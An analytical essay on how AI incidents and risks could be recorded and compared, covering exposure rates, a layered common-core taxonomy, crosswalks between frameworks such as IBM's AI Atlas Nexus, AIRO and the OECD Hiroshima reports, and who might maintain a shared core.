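Aviation events have the advantage of a clear beginning and end, which AI incidents often lack. Under the US definition in the FAA's *Business Rules*, an aircraft accident must happen between the time the first person boards for a flight and the time everyone has left the plane. A chatbot, by contrast, might reinforce someone's delusion over thousands of messages. Sidhu and colleagues point out that nobody has settled whether repeated failures, or one model's harm to many people, should count as one incident or many.

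The AI Incident Database lets its editors keep one record for a scam campaign and separate records for particular cases within it. A campaign with five well-documented victims could therefore have six records, and anyone adding up the losses would need to avoid counting those victims twice.

The causes of AI incidents are often harder to establish than those of plane crashes. Both can have several causes, but professional crash investigators have flight recorders and wreckage to examine. To explain why an emergency was missed at a hospital that uses a chatbot, an investigator would need the patient's messages, the chatbot's instructions and the nurses' rota. A journalist is unlikely to have any of these, so a database that relies on news reports may record only that a chatbot was involved.

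The biggest difference may be in counting exposures, the occasions on which harm could have happened. Aviation authorities know roughly how many flights take off, but few outsiders know how many risky conversations people have with chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate this for US users who sought support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
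| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

On these figures, the number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds while the rate per conversation fell by almost half. An incident database would show only the increase. The researchers concluded, with 59% probability, that chatbots were becoming safer per conversation while more people were exposed. They gave a 32% probability to the data being too uncertain to classify.

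The estimates depend on applying OpenAI's figures to every chatbot. OpenAI also measured harmful responses in especially challenging conversations, so the true number is probably lower. For cyberattacks and deepfake scams, Mengesha and colleagues couldn't identify a trend, partly because criminals don't report failed attempts.

A deployer can sometimes count exposures much more easily than an outsider. If the hospital's assistant missed 50 of 1,000 emergencies one year and 80 of 2,000 the next, the number of misses would rise by 60% but the rate would fall from 5% to 4%. If other hospitals published both numbers and defined an emergency the same way, researchers could divide total misses by total emergencies to get a combined rate without relying on the news.

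## Can a common core and local tailoring work together?

Hospitals could pool their figures on missed emergencies if they all defined an emergency the same way, but each also has to record details that a bank would never need. A layered framework tries to allow for both by having every organisation use a common core and add its own categories beneath it.

### How the layers fit together

An organisation may not delete core categories or core fields on the incident form. It can add any number of local categories, but must place each one under a core category. If a core category doesn't apply, the organisation marks it "not applicable" and records why. ISO 42001 already requires this for controls in its Statement of Applicability, and a layered framework would extend the requirement to risks.

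If the core used MIT's subdomains, part of it might look like this:

| Core category | Hospital's local categories | Bank's local categories |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information | Wrong drug dose | Wrong answer about fees |
| Loss of privacy | Leaked patient record | Account details shown to another customer |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Missed emergency | Complaint not passed to staff |
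| Competitive dynamics | Not applicable: the hospital doesn't develop models | Not applicable: the bank doesn't develop models |

Each organisation can still set its own thresholds.

A small experiment in *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of what companies' annual reports disclose about AI, suggests why the shared categories are useful. The researchers had a language model label 100 mentions of AI risk without giving it fixed categories. It classified 96 of them and produced 107 different labels, many of which were variants of one another, such as "AI fraud exposure" and "generative AI fraud risk". When the researchers merged the labels into eight themes, six matched categories on their fixed list of ten, the other two came close, and nothing suggested that the list was missing a category.

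However, the sample contained nothing from four of the ten categories, so it couldn't test those. And because companies write annual reports mainly for investors, the reports are a poor place to look for harms to other people.

### How crosswalks work

A crosswalk is a table that matches the categories of one framework to those of another. The simplest ones just put similar categories side by side, while more careful ones record how the two are related. The examples below come from AI Atlas Nexus, free software in which IBM matches its own list of AI risks to several others:

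| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Both categories cover the same thing | IBM's "impact on the environment" and NIST's "environmental impacts" |
| Close | The categories overlap enough to be interchangeable for some purposes | IBM's "toxic output" and NIST's "obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content" |
| Broader | The other category includes this one and more besides | From IBM's "evasion attack", which tricks a model with slightly altered input, to NIST's "information security" |
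| Narrower | The other category covers only part of this one | From NIST's "dangerous, violent, or hateful content" to IBM's "harmful code generation" |

IBM also uses a looser relation, "related", for categories that have something to do with each other.

Each match depends on an editor's judgement. Another editor might have chosen "related" for the last example, because IBM's definition of harmful code includes code that accidentally affects other systems, which is hard to describe as violent or hateful.

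Close matches can also inflate incident counts. IBM treats "toxic output" as close to two NIST categories, one for hateful content and one for obscene content. If a company recorded each of 100 toxic output incidents under both, the two totals would add up to 200.

### What happens when matches form a chain

Suppose the hospital's "wrong drug dose" has a broader match in a list for the health sector, "wrong clinical information". That category has a broader match in the core, "false or misleading information". The chain is logically sound, because every wrong dose is a piece of false information. But each step mixes the doses with other events:

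| | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug doses | 8 | 16 | Up 100% |
| Other wrong clinical information | 12 | 9 | Down 25% |
| **Health-sector total** | 20 | 25 | Up 25% |
| Banks' wrong answers about fees | 50 | 40 | Down 20% |
| **Core total** | 70 | 65 | Down 7% |

Wrong doses doubled, but someone who sees only the core total would think things had improved slightly. They also can't work out the number of wrong doses from the total, because a total of 65 could include anywhere from 0 to 65 of them.

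The solution is to keep the hospital's original label in the record and add the core category. A researcher can then use the core category to find the records and the local labels to count the doses. Comparing hospitals still takes some work, because two local labels under the same core category may describe quite different events.

Frameworks differ in other ways even when their categories match well. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares ISO 42001, the NIST framework and the EU AI Act, and finds that ordinary crosswalks hide differences in the frameworks' legal force, in what they govern and in how they classify risk. For example, the bank's credit-scoring tool is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, even if the bank finds little risk when it assesses the tool under the NIST framework. Dhiman proposes keeping each framework's result separate instead of merging them into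 one rating. This seems right, although nobody has yet tested it in a working organisation.

### AI Atlas Nexus, AIRO and VAIR

AI Atlas Nexus contained 556 risks when IBM demonstrated it in November 2025. They came from IBM's list, the MIT Repository, the NIST profile and several other sources. The software also links risks to actions NIST suggests, so a user can go from a risk in one list to a possible remedy in another.

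*AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) explains that organisations can load their own risks, questionnaires and matches between lists if they use the software's data format. So the hospital could add "missed emergency" and link it to MIT's category without waiting for IBM. A language model can also suggest which risks are relevant to a particular use. The paper doesn't report how often these suggestions or the matches are correct.

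IBM built the software partly on AIRO, the AI Risk Ontology. An ontology defines concepts and the relations between them in a form that software can process. AIRO has 56 kinds of concept, such as an AI system's purpose, the people it affects and the source of a risk. A companion vocabulary, VAIR, has 402 more specific terms, including 118 purposes and 44 sources of risk. Golpayegani and colleagues first put everything in one ontology, but it became harder to manage and reuse as it grew, so they separated the small core from the longer lists.

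AIRO distinguishes a risk's consequence, which affects objectives, from its impact on people, society or the environment. This helps one record accommodate both definitions of risk described at the start. For compulsive trading, the bank could enter possible lawsuits as a consequence and customers' losses as an impact.

Golpayegani and colleagues tried the vocabularies on three cases: an invented exam-monitoring tool, Uber's identity check for drivers, and a Spanish police system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The terms could describe all three, but the team didn't test whether two people would describe the same system in the same way. The team also found that 22 of 63 publications citing AIRO reused the ontology, compared with 8 of 58 for VAIR.

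Other researchers have measured how well software matches risks to categories or uses, though not with these tools. *Taxonomy-Aligned Risk Extraction from 10-K Filings with Autonomous Improvement Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system that finds risks in US companies' annual filings and matches them to 140 categories. It turns each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks the category with the most similar numbers. This step always picks a category, even when none fits. The researchers found that the similarity score alone couldn't identify the bad matches, so they added a language model to check the matches.

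*LITMUS* (2026) describes software that draws on research papers to match uses of AI to risks. On a sample of 50 records, it agreed with the majority of experts on 129 of 146 judgements (88%), while pairs of experts agreed 72% of the time. Agreeing with a majority is easier than agreeing with one other person, so these figures don't show that the software beat the experts. If three experts answered yes-or-no questions and each pair agreed 72% of the time, the average expert would match the majority 86% of the time. The software therefore did about as well as an expert on questions that experts often disagree about.

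### A sample incident record

This invented record shows how the layers could work for one of the hospital's missed emergencies:

| Layer | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Record number | H-0147 |
| Core | What happened | The assistant treated a message about chest pain as routine, and the patient had a heart attack |
| Core | Time of failure | 3 March, 21:40 |
| Core | Time of discovery | 4 March, 07:15 |
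| Core | System | Patient messaging assistant, with the name and version of the model |
| Core | Core categories | Lack of capability or robustness; overreliance and unsafe use |
| Core | Type and severity of harm | Physical; serious |
| Core | AI's connection to the harm | Contributing factor |
| Core | Did an attacker cause it? | No |
| Core | Exposure that month | 83 emergency messages, 4 missed |
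| Core | Shared fault number | None yet |
| Hospital | Local category | Missed emergency: chest pain |
| Hospital | Delay before a nurse read the message | 9 hours 35 minutes |
| Hospital | Staff on duty | No nurse assigned to routine messages overnight |
| Hospital | Patient's language | Portuguese |

The description, type of harm, severity and connection to AI correspond to mandatory criteria in the OECD's reporting framework. The developer could use the core fields to look for similar failures of the same model elsewhere. The hospital needs its own fields to see that night staffing was part of the problem. When it shares the record, it can leave out any of these fields that might identify the patient.

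The record has two core categories because the assistant made a mistake and the hospital relied on it too heavily. MIT's AI Risk Navigator, a website that connects the university's databases of risks, incidents, laws and safety measures, uses a single taxonomy for all of them. But Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) acknowledge in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* that each incident has only one domain, although many span several. Allowing two categories avoids this problem, as long as anyone calculating a total counts record numbers instead of categories.

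The patient's language is a local field here, but it would fit better in a layer between the core and the hospital, shared by the whole health sector. Hospitals could then combine their figures for each language group.

### What the Hiroshima reports show

The G7 countries started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, and the OECD developed a voluntary form on which organisations describe how they manage AI risks. They all answer the same questions but choose what to write. According to Brookings, the original form had 39 questions in seven sections and was meant to make companies' measures comparable.

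Twenty organisations, from large technology companies to small research and educational bodies, took part in the first round of G7 reporting, which the OECD published in April 2025. *G7 AI transparency reporting* found that comparability between their reports was "sometimes limited". Participants asked for a shared glossary, structured answers, yearly updates and separate versions for developers and deployers.

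The OECD released a simpler form in May 2026. Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo (2026) explain in *Inside AI risk management* that several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, so readers can count the organisations that report a practice and see how each carries it out. They received 31 reports between June and September.

The results for AI agents show what a common form makes possible. Russo and Choi (2026), in *Governing agentic AI*, found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents:

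| Practice | Organisations, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Reports specific ways of identifying risks from agents | 20 |
| Describes how it covers agents when managing risk throughout a system's life | 16 |
| Describes assessing the whole system, including the agent's tools, data and connections | 8 |

One of the eight, a very small firm, checks what each AI tool can connect to and what it could do without a person involved. Without common questions about agents, the OECD would have struggled to tell whether a company had no such practice or hadn't mentioned it. Even so, the figure in the last row may be too low, because some organisations may assess the whole system without saying so.

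These accounts are voluntary, so they probably give a flattering picture of the industry. They also don't show whether any of the practices reduce harm. But they are reasonable evidence that organisations of very different sizes can use one form without giving identical answers.

### Objections to a common core

A common core may become outdated quickly. For example, risk lists written for chatbots often leave out what can go wrong when an AI agent acts by itself. IBM's list had four main groups of risks in March 2025, and IBM has since added a fifth for agents.

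Broad concepts seem to last longer than specific ones. As Golpayegani and colleagues worked through seven versions of the EU AI Act between 2021 and 2024, they made only minimal changes to AIRO's concepts and relations but kept adding new, specific terms to VAIR. This supports keeping the common core small, although AIRO contains concepts such as "risk source" and "impact", which should be more stable than a list of actual risks.

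A common core also needs a way to add categories, and *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) shows one. The researchers tried to place 8,356 generated scenarios, 222 workplace incidents and 11 failures of AI agents in an existing taxonomy of generative AI risks. They looked for themes among the cases that didn't fit and used those themes to extend the taxonomy to 15 categories and 44 subcategories. A common core could be extended the same way if its form had an "other" box and someone regularly read the entries.

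Another objection is that a compulsory list turns into box-ticking. The Hiroshima results give this some support, because 20 organisations reported that they look for risks from agents but only eight described a thorough way of doing it. Software may make the problem worse. Bagehorn and colleagues suggest using language models to help people answer long compliance questionnaires, though they say that human checks remain essential. A hospital could soon produce fluent answers to every question without anyone there having thought about them.

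Asking for evidence is a better defence than asking for more text. For missed emergencies, the hospital could give the numbers of test messages and failures, which are harder to make up and easier to check. How people use the answers also matters. Participants in the first Hiroshima round strongly opposed ranking the reports because ranking could punish honesty.

A fixed core is a bigger burden for small organisations relative to their size. If each of 24 categories took ten minutes, the whole list would take four hours. That is little for a hospital with 5,000 staff, but the time per employee would be 1,000 times as large for a clinic with five. A professional body could reduce the work by drafting answers for clinics that use the same product in the same way. According to IT-Online, the OECD says its simpler form will help small and medium-sized firms, but one very small participant isn't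 enough to show that it does.

A core could also save time if it replaced other forms. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) reports a French research centre's comparison of the new Hiroshima form with the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice. In that comparison, 80% of the form's questions concern subjects in the EU rules, and 58% of those align strongly or partly with the rules. That is about 46% of all the questions, so a company could reuse much of its evidence but would still have to write many answers. The saving would go mainly to companies that already comply with the EU rules, and a small clinic may have no evidence to reuse.

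The most serious objection is that whoever edits the core has power over which harms count. The White House used this power openly when it instructed that misinformation be removed from the NIST framework. Choosing who sits on a standards committee can also influence which harms count, but less visibly. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that 78 of the 143 participants (55%) in the committee that writes European AI standards represented companies or consultancies (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). Academics made up 16% and civil society groups 9%, according to the figures the group put to the European Commission (2025), which replied that inclusiveness was a priority.

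Those figures show only who takes part, and outsiders can't easily find out whose arguments win. The Commission has said that participants share the committee's minutes and membership list among themselves, and has cited data protection and copyright as obstacles to wider access to the minutes. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). In a letter on the case, the Ombudsman pointed out that these standards form part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights.

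Layering limits an editor's power, because a hospital can restore a deleted category on its own list. But other organisations may not do the same, and the harm would then disappear from the combined figures. Editors should therefore retire old categories instead of deleting them, so that people can still use and search for them. Golpayegani and colleagues did something similar in VAIR, where they kept the terms for uses that legislators had dropped from drafts of the high-risk list.

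### Objections to layering

Crosswalks need constant upkeep. Linking each of the 74 frameworks in the MIT Repository directly to every other would mean maintaining 2,701 crosswalks (74 × 73 ÷ 2), while linking each one to a common core would take only 74. But every comparison between two frameworks would then go through the core, and chaining matches this way loses detail.

Small errors build up in IBM's demonstration. It lists one pair of categories as both "close" and "related", and enters some matches twice. A note in the code gives the total as 518 risks, although the program counted 556. These errors don't matter much to a researcher who is browsing, but they could distort an automatic count.

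A crosswalk can also become outdated when laws change. Dhiman notes that Colorado's original AI law, which the state repealed and replaced in 2026, let companies use the NIST framework or ISO 42001 as part of a legal defence. A crosswalk that still mentioned that defence could seriously mislead a company. Dhiman keeps the matches in a public file with a history of every change, which makes errors easier to trace but doesn't ensure that anyone corrects them.

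The other worry is that organisations will routinely use "not applicable" to avoid addressing risks. Their motive is strongest when the harm falls on other people. Requiring them to give a reason won't help much if "not relevant to our business" is good enough.

A useful reason is a fact that someone else could check. The bank might write that market manipulation doesn't apply because its assistant can't place trades or recommend shares. If the bank later lets the assistant place trades, the reason is no longer true and the bank has to reconsider. For catastrophic risks, a deployer could instead name the organisation that assesses them, usually the model's developer. The clinic then wouldn't have to invent an answer, and a missing name might show that nobody had done the assessment.

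Regulators could check a random sample of answers. Suppose 200 hospitals mark "unequal performance across groups" as not applicable, and 20 of them give a false reason. A regulator that checked 20 of the 200 at random would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one false reason. Little direct evidence shows how often organisations would abuse the "not applicable" option, so whoever ran such a scheme should publish how often organisations use it for each category.

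### Who could maintain the core?

Several organisations already maintain something that could serve as part of a core:

| Possible maintainer | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Already has a company form and an incident framework | Cannot make anyone use them |
| CEN and CENELEC | EU law can give their standards legal weight | Business participants are in the majority, and the minutes are not public |
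| NIST | Many other frameworks already build on its work | The US government can order changes to the wording |
| MIT | Its taxonomy already connects several databases | Has no authority over companies, and relied on a grant-funded fellowship to build the Navigator |
| IBM | Its crosswalks are free and machine-readable | Sells AI and software for managing it, so has a commercial interest |
| W3C community group | Adopts terms by consensus, and anyone can join | Few people use its AI vocabulary so far |

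The W3C, which develops web standards, hosts the group in the last row. The group accepted AIRO and VAIR into a larger vocabulary that began with data protection, so both now have a regular process for updates. But Golpayegani and colleagues found only two studies that had used AIRO through that vocabulary.

The position of the European bodies may change. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) describes a Commission proposal to replace the law that governs European standard-setting. The Ombudsman has also asked whether the Commission would write its own specifications if the AI standards are deficient. Commission specifications would make it clearer who was responsible for the wording, but would also give one institution more control over it.

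No single candidate is good at everything, so dividing the work may be better. The OECD looks like the strongest choice for the report fields, since it has tried a common form with organisations of different sizes and many governments take part in its decisions. An open technical group could maintain the crosswalks, which need frequent small corrections more than political agreement. Adding or retiring a core category means deciding which harms matter, so whoever decides should publish the reasons and give patients, customers and other affected people a vote.
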